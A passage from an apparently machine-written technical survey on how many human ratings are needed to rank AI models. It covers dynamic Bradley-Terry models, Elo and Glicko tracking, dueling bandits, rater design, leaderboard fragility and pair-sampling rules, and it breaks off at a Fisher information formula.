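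*A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to compute scores that change over time without searching for the best fit. The scores come from a random walk among the items. At each step, the walker at item i picks one of the n items at random and moves to it with a probability equal to that item's weighted share of wins over i. The walker therefore spends more time at strong items, and the long-run share of time spent at each item is its score. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, these shares are proportional to e raised to the power of the usual scores. A new vote on a pair changes only two rows of the table of move probabilities, so two short matrix calculations update the whole ranking, which saves computing time but doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed.

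The error bound looks better than that of Bong and colleagues. With n items and at least M votes per pair, the best kernel width is of the order of (nM)<sup>−1/5</sup> and the error is of the order of (nM)<sup>−2/5</sup>, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many votes instead of eight times as many. The improvement comes from a stronger assumption, that every score follows a smooth curve without kinks or jumps. Such a curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so votes from just before date t bias the estimate in one direction, votes from just after bias it in the other, and most of the bias cancels.

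That cancellation needs votes from after the date in question, which don't yet exist for today. The theorem covers only dates strictly inside the record. On the latest date, a weighted average lags again, as in the calculation for one pair. Smoothness therefore helps more with reconstructing how a model's quality changed last year than with ranking the models available now.

### Elo and Glicko as trackers

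Trackers update the scores after every vote and don't need to store the old ones. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, compare several that people use in sport and games. The simplest is the Elo system, an update rule that shares its name with the scale on which leaderboards report scores. (A leaderboard can use the scale without the rule, for instance by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its whole record.) If the current scores give A a chance p of beating B, then after the vote

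$$x_A \leftarrow x_A + \gamma\,(y - p)$$

where y is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and B's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. An expected result changes little and an upset changes more. Chess uses a γ of 10, 20 or 40 points, depending on the player's experience.

Elo doesn't state an assumption about drift, but a constant γ implies one. For two nearly equal items that meet only each other, each new vote shrinks the influence of all earlier votes by a fraction of about γ/347. With γ at 20, a vote loses half its influence after 12 more votes, and the estimate is about as noisy as an average of the last 34 votes. Even without drift, the estimated win probability is typically off by 8.6 percentage points, which is far too much for ranking close AI models. A γ of about 1.9 would give the same noise and lag as the 368-vote window. Any fixed γ suits only one rate of drift.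 Even so, Duffield and colleagues note that studies in several sports have found Elo's predictions surprisingly hard to beat.

Glicko, a later rating system, also tracks how uncertain each score is. Its underlying model makes the drift explicit: each item's score follows a random walk, taking independent random steps whose variance adds up to q per unit of time. While an item waits for its next vote, the variance v that describes the uncertainty of its score grows at that rate. When the vote arrives, the score moves further the more uncertain it was. In a closely related method, the extended Kalman filter, the update in Bradley-Terry units is

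$$x_A \leftarrow x_A + \frac{v_A}{1 + p(1-p)(v_A + v_B)}\,(y - p)$$

after which both variances shrink. Suppose that a new model with a standard deviation of one unit meets an established model with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the same score. If the newcomer wins, it rises by about 69 Elo points while the established model loses less than one. Under the Elo rule with γ at 20, each would have moved by 10.

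If q is zero, the model reduces to fixed Bradley-Terry scores, and new votes hardly change the score of an item that already has many. If q is positive, the uncertainty in a regularly rated item's score settles at a level where each vote reduces it as much as drift increases it between votes. Duffield and colleagues estimate the drift rate from past results by choosing the value that makes the recorded outcomes most probable.

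A random walk is harder to track than a steady drift because it can move quickly over short periods. Its typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, so dividing the time between votes by four only halves the movement between them. As a result, halving the tracking error takes sixteen times as many votes per month.

| Assumption about the drift | Votes per month needed to halve the error |
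|---|---|
| Win probabilities move at a limited speed | 8 times as many |
| Scores follow smooth curves, with votes available from before and after the date | 5.7 times as many |
| Scores follow a random walk | 16 times as many |

These factors describe how the error shrinks under each assumption, but which assumption produces the largest error at a given number of votes depends on how strong the drift is.

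A tracker can also use later votes to revise its estimate of an earlier score, which Duffield and colleagues call smoothing. When scores follow a slow random walk and votes arrive regularly, smoothing roughly halves the squared error, so the revised ranking for last month can be more accurate than today's ranking.

Duffield and colleagues' versions assume that all items drift at the same rate and independently of one another. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models. A developer may replace one model overnight and leave another unchanged for a year, and a change in the mix of prompts can raise or lower several models' ratings together.

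### Sudden changes

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) distinguishes gradual drift from abrupt shifts, and passive methods from active ones. A passive method always gives old votes less weight. An active method keeps them at full weight until it detects a change, then discards them. When changes are rare and large, as when a developer replaces a model, an active method can keep many more votes at full weight than a passive one.

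Their detection procedure keeps a window of votes for every pair of items, compares the number of wins in the older and newer halves, and starts again from nothing if the difference exceeds a threshold. For a nearly even pair with w votes in the window, the difference between the halves' win rates has a standard deviation of about 1/√w. By the earlier standard of a 5% test with 90% power, detecting a jump of ten percentage points takes a window of about 1,050 votes, half of them from after the jump. Repeated checks would need a stricter threshold and therefore more votes.

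A full set of such windows for fifty items would contain about 1.3 million votes. When organisers know the date of a change, for example because the developer announced a new version, they can avoid collecting most of these votes by treating the new version as a new item.

### Choosing pairs while preferences change

The method of Kolpaczki and colleagues belongs to a body of theory called dueling bandits. A learner (here, the program that runs the ratings) repeatedly chooses two items and records which one a person prefers. It is designed to keep choosing good items, and its failure to do so is measured by regret. The regret of one vote is the average margin by which the best item at that moment beats the two items shown. For example, if the best item is shown with an item it beats 60% of the time, the margins are 0 (against itself) and 0.1 (60% minus 50%), so the regret is 0.05.

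Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove how fast the total regret must grow when win probabilities change. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two rates are

$$\sqrt{SKT} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

Here K is the number of items, T is the number of votes, and S is the number of stable stretches between abrupt changes in the win probabilities. V measures gradual movement by summing, over the whole campaign, the largest change in any pair's win probability from one vote to the next. Saha and Gupta give an algorithm that achieves both rates and prove that no algorithm can improve on either by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

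In the algorithm, two copies of a standard learning rule each pick one item to show. Each copy gives more weight to items that win and picks items roughly in proportion to their weights. After every vote, each copy also gives every item a small share of the total weight, so an item that has been losing for months can recover quickly if it improves.

With ten items, 100,000 votes and S equal to 10, the first formula gives a total regret of about 3,200, or 0.03 per vote. If the win probabilities instead drift steadily by L per vote, V is L × T and the second formula becomes (KL)<sup>1/3</sup> × T. The regret per vote is then the same however long the campaign lasts, and it depends on the cube root of L, as the error of the best window does.

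Regret bounds limit the quality lost by showing items worse than the best one, not the number of ratings needed for a correct ranking. An algorithm with low regret soon stops showing weak items, so it may never collect enough ratings to order them. Mistaking a near-equal item for the best also adds almost no regret. A campaign that collects enough votes to rank every item has to show weak items often and will have high regret. Regret matters on a public website, where visitors get worse answers while the site experiments, but a company that pays raters to produce a full ranking has little reason to minimise it.

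One bound in Kolpaczki and colleagues' paper does limit the number of votes, specifically those that their method Beat the Winner Reset gives to pairs without the best item. In this method, the current favourite faces one challenger at a time, and the first of the two to reach a set number of wins becomes or remains the favourite. The required number rises while the same item keeps winning and drops back when a challenger beats it, so that a new best item can take over quickly. With ten items, a smallest margin of 0.06 between the best item and any other, and a million votes, the bound allows about 800,000 votes on pairs without the best item for every stable period. That is too loose to plan with, and the required number of wins can't be set without knowing the smallest margin.

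### Which changes matter, and whether a method can notice them

Achieving the first of Saha and Gupta's rates requires knowing S in advance. Without it, their guarantee weakens to S√(KT), which is three times as large when there are nine stable stretches. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removes this requirement and counts a change only when a different item starts to beat every other more than half the time. Under the earlier count, S can be as large as the number of votes if two poor items keep swapping places, even though the best item stays the same and is no harder to find.

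Their algorithm drops items that clearly lose, but brings all of them back for trial periods that start at random times and vary in length. If every item has failed, it treats this as a sign that preferences have changed and starts over. The smaller count suits someone who needs only the best item. If a leaderboard publishes a full order, a swap between the thirtieth and thirty-first models also makes the ranking wrong.

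In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) use a still narrower count, which includes only significant shifts. A shift is significant only once every item has, over some stretch of votes, built up regret greater than √(K × the length of the stretch). Until then, at least one item has remained a safe choice, even if it was never quite the best. Suk and Agarwal ask whether a learner can achieve regret of about √(KL̃T) without knowing L̃, the number of significant shifts, beforehand.

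It can, if the items always have an order that satisfies two conditions. For any three items ranked i, j, k from best to worst, the margin between i and k must be at least as large as each of the other two margins, and no larger than their sum. Bradley-Terry win probabilities satisfy both conditions. The earlier example of A, B and C fails the first, because A ranks above B head to head but beats C only 55% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time.

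Unless both conditions hold, the task can be impossible. Suk and Agarwal construct a case with three items in which a coin toss before each vote decides between two sets of preferences. Under one set, the first item always beats the third, and the second item sits between them, with each neighbouring pair almost even. The other set reverses these preferences. The second item is always close to the best, so no significant shift occurs. But over time the votes on every pair split evenly, and they would look the same if a different item were the one always close to the best. Any learner therefore has a regret of at least T/8 over T votes in some such case, or 0.125 per vote.

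Preferences that flip at random between votes are less artificial than they sound, because two kinds of prompts that favour opposite models and arrive in random order would produce the same votes. A leaderboard that averages over prompts would correctly report a three-way tie in average performance. The result limits attempts to follow whichever item is best at each moment, but it does not prevent ranking average performance over a stable mix of prompts.

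### Keeping a whole order up to date

*Comparison Patrols on Drifting Orders* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) studies a full ranking that changes while someone maintains it. In the model, neighbouring items in the true order swap places at random moments, averaging α swaps per comparison. The maintainer makes one comparison at a time, and the answer is always correct.

Their method, the patrol, works down the current list, comparing each item with the next and swapping the two if they are in the wrong order. It records the date of every check and returns to the top when it reaches the bottom. With n items, the latest check on any item is never more than 2(n − 1) comparisons old. For fifty items that is 98 comparisons, and no schedule could guarantee less than about a quarter of that.

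Even a recently checked item may be in the wrong position. Alpay and Sarıoğlu prove that if the organisers fix the sequence of pairs in advance, then after an initial period the expected number of pairs in the wrong order is at least (n − 1)/24 multiplied by α or 1, whichever is smaller. The result applies to lists of at least 32 items, at all but very high drift rates, however the organisers analyse the answers. If two neighbours have swapped an odd number of times since they were last compared with each other, and the items around them haven't moved, no other comparison can reveal the change. The patrol chooses pairs based on its current list, so its sequence isn't fixed in advance, but a separate proof gives the same lower bound for it. Its error in simulations was much larger than this bound. At one swap per comparison, it left about n/2 pairs in the wrong order, which for fifty items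 would be about 25 of the 1,225 pairs.

After a sudden upheaval, the organisers can continue the patrol or sort the list again from scratch. If no item is listed more than d places too low, the patrol restores the order within (d + 1)(n − 1) comparisons, as long as nothing else moves. Inserting fifty items one by one into a new list takes at most 237 comparisons, so the patrol's limit is lower only when d is three or less. Alpay and Sarıoğlu also describe patrolling first and re-sorting if the list still needs corrections after a set number of rounds. This takes at most about twice the lower of the two limits, and the organisers don't need to know how large the upheaval was.

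This model's weakness for human ratings is that it assumes correct answers. If each neighbouring pair took 730 votes to settle, as a pair does when the better item wins 56% of votes, one pass through fifty items would take about 36,000 votes, or 18 to 36 days at Chatbot Arena's early pace. Neighbours on a leaderboard are often closer than that, so they would need even more votes. When quality changes gradually, two items are also equal in quality at the moment they swap places, so votes are least informative when the order changes.

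Alpay and Sarıoğlu's floor is a direct lower bound on ranking under drift. They cite an earlier proof by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues that the number of misordered pairs must also grow in proportion to n when the maintainer chooses comparisons adaptively and one swap occurs per step. Both results concern how the order decays between checks. Saha and Gupta's lower bounds do allow for noisy votes, but they are bounds on regret. None of these bounds gives the number of noisy votes per month needed to keep many drifting items in the right order, and the limit derived above, that δ³ must be at least about twice L, covers only a single pair.

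## How many ratings real comparisons need

Every limit so far depends on the preference margin δ, and recorded votes show how large that margin is between real models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reanalysed votes from Chatbot Arena and from MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions on which several people compare each pair of models.

### Margins in recorded votes

Lee discarded ties, kept the 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, and computed each pair's margin from its share of wins. To estimate how often n votes are enough to detect a difference, Lee repeatedly drew n votes at random from a pair's record, with replacement, and tested whether the win rate differed from 50%. Lee also calculated how many votes each margin δ requires for a 5% test with 90% power, using the formula 2.63/δ².

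Most of the Arena pairs were easy to rank. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of decisive votes, so 26 votes would have been enough. Only six pairs (18%) had a margin of 0.10 or less. According to Lee's abstract, most comparisons have small margins and need far more votes than people usually collect, but this fits only the closest pairs.

Lee says those six pairs need 500 votes or more. The formula gives about 500 at the group's median margin, 0.072, but 263 at a margin of 0.10, so Lee's figure holds only for the closer half of the group. Close pairs also tie more often, in about 21% of votes compared with 11% for all 34 pairs, so 500 decisive votes would take about 640 votes in total.

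Lee repeated the analysis on Pick-a-Pic, where people choose between two AI-generated images, and on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code two models wrote.

| Data | Pairs | Share with a margin of 0.10 or less | Median margin in that group | Decisive votes needed at that median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 18% | 0.072 | 510 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 20% | 0.037 | 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 | 14% | 0.045 | 1,300 |
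| BigCodeArena | 66 | 41% | 0.049 | 1,100 |

The last column applies the formula to the medians. Lee reports about 1,600 for Pick-a-Pic and 1,364 for BigCodeArena, which would fit 95% power better than the stated 90%. The number of BigCodeArena pairs is also puzzling, because Lee describes ten models, which form only 45 pairs.

The shares of 14% and 41% are rough because Lee included Pick-a-Pic and BigCodeArena pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, which is too few to tell close pairs from lopsided ones. A model that wins 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of winning four to six of ten votes, in which case the pair counts as close. An exactly even pair has about the same chance of landing outside the close group.

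Noise affects the Arena figures too. After 200 votes, two equally good models would show a margin of about 0.03 on average. The formula would then give roughly 3,000 as the number of votes needed to rank them, even though neither is better. Resampling has the same problem because it treats the recorded win rate as the true one. With enough draws, it detects a difference in any pair whose recorded votes aren't split exactly in half.

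The 34 pairs may also be easier to tell apart than the ones people care about. On SciArena, the top two models are 25 points apart, a gap that would take about 2,000 decisive votes to detect.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the margin before setting a budget. Such a pilot can identify lopsided pairs, but it is too imprecise to set the budget for a close one. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, and the formula gives a budget of 731 votes. But a win rate from 50 votes has a standard error of seven percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. The pair might need only 66 votes, or it might be exactly even. A pair with a true win rate of 53% needs about 2,900 votes, yet in roughly one pilot in four, one model or the other would win at least 60% of the votes, which would put the budget at 263 or less.

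Among pairs in Lee's data with at least 200 votes, the margin after 50 votes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the final margin, so large reversals must have been rare. But the same standard error would make a drift of three or four points, enough to reverse a close pair, hard to see.

### Whether curated prompts widen the margins

Lee argues that curated prompts such as MT-Bench's make differences between models easier to detect, but the margins in the same paper are smaller on MT-Bench than on the Arena. The median is 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on the Arena, and the tenth percentiles are 0.047 and 0.082. By these figures, MT-Bench needs more votes, but the comparison is very uncertain because there are only 15 pairs. Lee's 95% interval for MT-Bench's tenth percentile runs from 0.007 to 0.230, which corresponds to anywhere from 50 to 54,000 votes.

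Another of Lee's analyses does favour MT-Bench. When Lee drew 50 votes from each pair, the median test statistic was 6.6 on MT-Bench and 3.9 on the Arena. But a statistic of 6.6 from 50 votes implies a margin of about 0.34, which is hard to reconcile with the reported median of 0.285.

Lee's explanation is that curated prompts reduce noise. For pairs of models in both collections, the variance in win rates between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on the Arena as on MT-Bench. But more than 99.9% of Arena prompts have only one vote for a given pair. The win rate on such a prompt is either 0 or 1, so the variance between prompts includes disagreement between people as well as differences between the prompts. On MT-Bench, several votes on each question average out some of that disagreement, so the variance would look smaller even if the questions were no more consistent than the Arena's prompts.

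Lee compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for correlation between votes on the same prompt, and found almost no difference. This is a weak check for correlated votes, because almost every prompt had only one vote. It also doesn't cover correlation between votes by the same visitor.

Curated prompts could still widen the margins between models if designers picked tasks on which they differ, but the model that leads on those tasks might not lead on the prompts people usually send.

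### Dividing votes among kinds of prompts

If two models differ mainly on certain kinds of prompts, organisers might save votes by concentrating on those. Lee's theorems apply to this case. If the models have a margin of δ<sub>i</sub> on prompts of type i, each vote on that type carries about 2δ<sub>i</sub>² units of information for distinguishing them from an equal pair. When the votes carry K units in total, the false-alarm rate plus the rate of missed differences is at least ½e<sup>−K</sup>. Keeping that sum to 15%, as a 5% test with 90% power does, requires at least 1.2 units. The number of votes given by the formula 2.63/δ² carries about 5.3 units, so the bound confirms how the requirement scales but not the exact number of votes.

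Suppose type i receives N<sub>i</sub> votes. Lee proves that the worst-case error depends on the smallest ratio N<sub>i</sub>/w<sub>i</sub>, because the whole difference between the models might lie in the type that receives the fewest votes relative to its share. With two equally common types and 1,000 votes, a 900/100 split might leave only 100 informative votes, whereas an even split guarantees 500. Dividing votes in proportion to each type's share therefore gives the best protection, and no adaptive rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the exponent of the error.

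The worst case in the theorem's proof puts the entire difference in one type of prompt, whereas Lee interprets the theorem as a result about differences spread evenly over prompts. If the margin were the same on every type, every vote would be equally informative, and any division of votes among the types would detect the difference equally well.

A more serious problem is that the theorem requires only that the weighted average of δ<sub>i</sub>² reach a certain size, and squaring removes the sign. If model A wins 70% of comparisons on coding prompts and loses 70% on equally common writing prompts, the average of δ<sub>i</sub>² is 0.04, although neither model is better overall. The theorem limits how easily a test can detect that two models differ on some prompts, which is a separate problem from detecting which one is better on average.

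Lee also analyses a two-stage method. It collects a few votes on every type, keeps the 10% to 30% of types with the largest estimated squared margins, and collects the remaining votes on those. This improves detection when a few types account for most of the difference. But the final test pools the votes from the selected types, so opposite preferences can still cancel. A model that wins the test is better on the selected types but may not be better on the full mix.

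Replaying recorded votes provided little support for the two-stage method. On the Arena, Lee grouped prompts into broad types, for instance by language, and found no average gain. On MT-Bench, treating each question as its own type raised the average chance of detection from 6.7% to 8.1%, both barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate.

When the goal is a ranking, a standard result from survey sampling gives a better reason to divide votes proportionally. An estimate of the average win rate is most precise when each type gets votes in proportion to w<sub>i</sub>√(p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)), where p<sub>i</sub> is the win rate on that type. The square root falls only from 0.50 when the models are evenly matched to 0.40 when one wins 80% of the time. Proportional division is therefore close to optimal unless one model wins nearly every vote on some types.

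### More prompts or more raters per prompt

Organisers also have to decide how many people should judge each prompt. (The choice arises only when ranking models. To rank responses to a single prompt, every rating goes to that prompt.) Suppose they can afford B votes on a pair of models and collect K votes on each of B/K prompts. Let σ<sub>p</sub>² be the variance of the win rate between prompts and σ<sub>v</sub>² the variance from disagreement between people about the same prompt. The squared standard error of the overall win rate is then

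$$\frac{K\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_v^2}{B}$$

which is smallest at K = 1. A second vote on the same prompt reduces only the noise from disagreement, while a vote on a new prompt reduces both kinds.

The best number of raters per prompt, K, can change when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs r times as much as a rating, the best K is √r × σ<sub>v</sub>/σ<sub>p</sub>. With a correlation of 0.2 between votes on the same prompt, σ<sub>v</sub>/σ<sub>p</sub> is 2. Two raters per prompt are then best if a new prompt costs as much as a rating. Three, as in GDPval, would be best if a new prompt cost a little over twice as much as a rating.

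Many evaluations collect human labels, such as how toxic a comment is, and measure how closely each model's answers match them, rather than asking people to compare the models. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that such evaluations can benefit from a large number of raters on each prompt. They fitted a simulator to seven collections of human ratings, including ratings of offensive tweets, product reviews and abusive conversations. For each text, it generated K human ratings, K answers from a model A that followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and K answers from a model B whose average was shifted up or down by a random amount of at most ε. They then looked for the smallest number of human ratings that made A's advantage statistically significant.

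When models were scored on toxic comments by the average distance between a model's mean answer and the mean human rating, that number was 500 at ε = 0.2, with 50 raters on each of ten comments. It rose to 2,000 at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.05, both with 100 raters per comment. Halving the difference between the models took four or five times as many ratings, much as the 1/δ² rule predicts. Some collections needed far more, such as the tweets about elections, protests and COVID-19, which took 100,000 ratings at ε = 0.05.

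Large groups of raters help here because a distance can't be negative. In a head-to-head contest, a mistaken vote for A on one prompt can cancel a mistaken vote for B on another. But when distance is measured from a single rater's noisy label, even a perfect model will look wrong, and averaging over more comments won't remove that error. A small shift in model B becomes visible only when the noise in each comment's average rating is smaller than the shift. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ and the shift is s, this takes on the order of σ²/s² raters per comment. Beyond that, adding comments helps more than adding raters.

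Homan and colleagues reach a different conclusion for Wins, the share of texts on which A's average is closer to the human average. They say this metric benefits more from additional texts than from additional raters. Their tables support this when the models are clearly different, but for close models the best designs usually had many raters under this metric too. At ε = 0.1, the best design used 100 raters per text in six of the seven collections, and at ε = 0.05 in all four where Wins reached significance.

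*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for labels that are categories, such as safe, unsafe or unsure. It simulates a model B whose labels follow the human distribution, except for a fraction ε that follow a random distribution. The simulations used totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between one and 500 raters per text. The table gives the smallest totals that reached significance at ε = 0.3, with the best number of raters per text in brackets.

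| Texts and labels | Ratings needed for accuracy | Ratings needed for total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Social media comments: toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot conversations: safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Texts rated across 21 countries: offensiveness | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs: point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs: job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

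Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's most common answer matches the most common human label. It usually works best with one or two raters, because with many answers per text, a slightly worse model's most common answer also matches the most common human label. Total variation measures the distance between the full distributions of answers, so it can still detect the difference between the models.

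Even then, a large group of raters doesn't always help. In one set of simulations based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings in total, model A scored better on total variation in 86% of runs with one rater per comment, 77% with 25, and 87% with 250. On accuracy, A's share of clear wins fell from 86% to 23%.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this research for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 ratings can give highly reproducible results if the design suits the metric. That total comes from comparisons in which 30% of model B's answers follow a random distribution. For smaller differences, Homan and colleagues' totals run to tens of thousands of ratings. The advice to use more than ten raters per item is for metrics that compare distributions of labels. For a leaderboard built on head-to-head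 votes, a new prompt for each vote is usually a better use of the budget.

### Which rater judges which outputs

All of those simulations treat the ratings of different texts as independent, although most raters judge many texts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same raters had labelled batches of 20 comments. Detecting a difference in accuracy at ε = 0.3 took 500 ratings when raters were drawn separately for each comment and 2,500 when they were drawn for whole batches. The paper tested only 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. For mean absolute error, the smallest sufficient total only doubled.

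Head-to-head votes can have the same problem. A rater who likes long answers will tend to favour the wordier model. Suppose ten people each cast 73 votes on a pair where one model wins 56% of the time, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.02. The correction for clustering reduces the 730 votes to the equivalent of about 300 independent ones. A small panel can therefore need many more votes than the basic formula gives, even if every prompt is new.

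Careful assignment of raters can remove some of this noise. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied this in machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and the severity of the errors determined its score. Three translators scored every system's translation of each of 181 documents, with 15 systems for English to German and 13 for English to Chinese. The team simulated many smaller studies by choosing subsets of these ratings, then checked whether repeating a study gave the same ranking.

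Stable ranking probability is the chance that a second study agrees with all the significant differences in the first. If the first study finds that A is significantly better than B and that C is significantly better than D, the second must also place A above B and C above D, though its differences needn't be significant. If it gets one pair wrong, the whole comparison fails. If the first study finds no significant differences, the comparison passes automatically, so readers also need to know how many differences a design can detect. The measure also doesn't show whether the repeated ranking is correct.

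The most useful change was to have the same rater score every system's translation of a given document, so that a strict rater lowers every system's score on that document rather than only some systems' scores. For English to German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations freely. In a head-to-head vote, the same rater always judges both models, but with separate scores the organisers have to arrange this.

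For the same total number of ratings, scoring each translation once gave more stable rankings than scoring half as many documents twice. This agrees with the formula for head-to-head votes, because systems in this study are ranked by their average scores, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Equal workloads across raters gave more stable rankings for German, but very unequal workloads did so for Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese raters, who often disagreed about individual documents but largely agreed on the overall order of the systems. The ranking was therefore much the same whoever did most of the work. The team still recommends equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training. They give weaker support to rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread, which helped most when different raters had scored different systems' versions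 of a document.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

First place on a leaderboard can depend on very few votes, even when tens of thousands have been cast. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset, or 0.003% of the total, changed the top model from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, the voter had preferred a much weaker model's answer to the one from GPT-4-0125-preview. One voter, who asked how to make Python classes that others could install, chose Vicuna-13b. The other, a computer science student who asked for C++ projects to put on a CV, chose StripedHyena-Nous-7B.

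These two votes had so much influence because they were upsets, which pull harder on a Bradley-Terry score than expected results do, as they also do under the Elo rule. If the model gives GPT-4 a 95% chance of beating Vicuna, a loss pulls on GPT-4's score 19 times as hard as a win. These pulls balance when GPT-4 wins 19 of 20 votes, as the model predicts, so removing only the losses makes GPT-4 look better than the full record does.

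The change also shows how close the top two models were. Suppose a model has 1,800 decisive votes, about the average in a collection of 57,000 votes on 64 models, and a typical vote carries moderate information (p(1 − p) = 0.2, where p is the predicted win probability). Removing two losses in comparisons it had a 95% predicted chance of winning would raise its score by about 0.9 Elo points, but the score's standard error would be about 9 points. A lead that two votes can reverse is therefore too small to distinguish statistically from a tie.

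The percentage of votes that must be removed to reverse a result can exaggerate its fragility. If one item wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes in a two-item contest, its lead of 200 is two standard deviations, and removing just over 2% of the votes reverses it. If it wins 501,000 of a million votes, its lead of 2,000 is also two standard deviations, but removing just over 0.2% is enough. The two results are equally strong statistically, although reversing the second requires removing ten times as many votes.

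Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the analysis to adding votes and reversing their outcomes. Refitting the leaderboard for every possible change would take too long, so they estimate each vote's influence from how the scores would respond if that vote counted slightly less. They change the most influential votes first and refit at the end to check the result. Since this shortcut may miss a smaller set of changes that would also replace the top item, the counts below are upper limits on the number needed.

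| Data | Votes or games | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

The basketball result shows that this sensitivity can arise whenever the top two items are close, even when the outcomes are game scores rather than human opinions of AI.

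Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counts a reversal only if the confidence intervals of the two items no longer overlap after the change. Such a reversal took 13 times as many changes on average, but in several datasets changing at most 5% of the votes was still enough. By contrast, changing randomly chosen votes barely affected the order of the models.

That contrast distinguishes this sensitivity from ordinary sampling error. A confidence interval describes how much a ranking might vary if the organisers collected another random sample of honest votes, where unusual votes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. It doesn't cover errors that all favour the same model, such as votes from a group trying to promote it or a filter that removes a particular kind of vote. Influence scores show how few such votes could change the result, but not whether any of the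 votes are wrong.

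## Simulated tests of sampling rules

Organisers can choose which pair of models to show the next visitor. Researchers mostly test rules for this choice in simulation, because a live platform can't collect the same month of votes twice under different rules. Some simulations generate votes from known win probabilities and compare the resulting ranking with the true one. Others draw on recorded votes and use the ranking from the full record in place of the true one. All the rules below are for ranking models rather than single responses.

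### Choosing the next pair

Suppose X seems to beat Y 53% of the time and Y seems to beat Z 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives X a 77% chance of beating Z. On the Elo scale, X leads Y by 21 points and Y leads Z by 191. Suppose also that visitors have cast 100 votes between X and Y, 50 between Y and Z, and 25 between X and Z.

Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule, which Chiang and colleagues designed, shows each pair with a probability proportional to

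$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{S}{n+1}}$$

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and S is the estimated variance of a single vote. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, test this rule with S = p(1 − p), where p is the pair's win rate. In the example, the three weights are 0.00025, 0.00060 and 0.00163, so the next visitor sees X–Y with 10% probability, Y–Z with 24% and X–Z with 66%. X–Z has the most predictable outcome of the three, but it also has the fewest votes, and the vote count matters more. In the long run, a pair where one model wins 90% of the time gets about 82% as many votes as an even pair. The rule therefore ends up close to uniform sampling.

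*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes inside two consumer apps. Its proximity rule normally pairs a model only with its neighbours, the models whose scores differ from its own by less than a threshold h. The rule picks a starting model i with a weight of 1 − n<sub>i</sub>/n<sub>max</sub>, where n<sub>i</sub> is the smallest number of votes between i and any of its neighbours, and n<sub>max</sub> is the largest number for any pair. It then picks an opponent j from i's neighbours with a probability proportional to e<sup>−n<sub>ij</sub>/τ</sup>, where n<sub>ij</sub> is the number of votes on that pair and τ controls how strongly the rule favours pairs with few votes.

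With h at 200 points, the rule cannot pair X with Z. X's only neighbour is Y, and that pair already has the most votes, so X has a weight of zero. Y and Z each have a weight of one half. If the rule starts with Z, it must choose Y. If it starts with Y and τ is 50, it chooses Z 73% of the time and X 27% of the time. Overall, it shows Y–Z with 87% probability and X–Y with 13%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, choose pairs by Fisher information, a measure of how much a vote narrows down the scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, one vote on a pair with win probability p carries p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between the two scores. An even pair gives 0.25 units and a pair 1,000 Elo points apart gives 0.003, about 80 times less. For the whole set of models, these contributions add up to a matrix:

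$$I = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\, p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,(e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^{\top}$$

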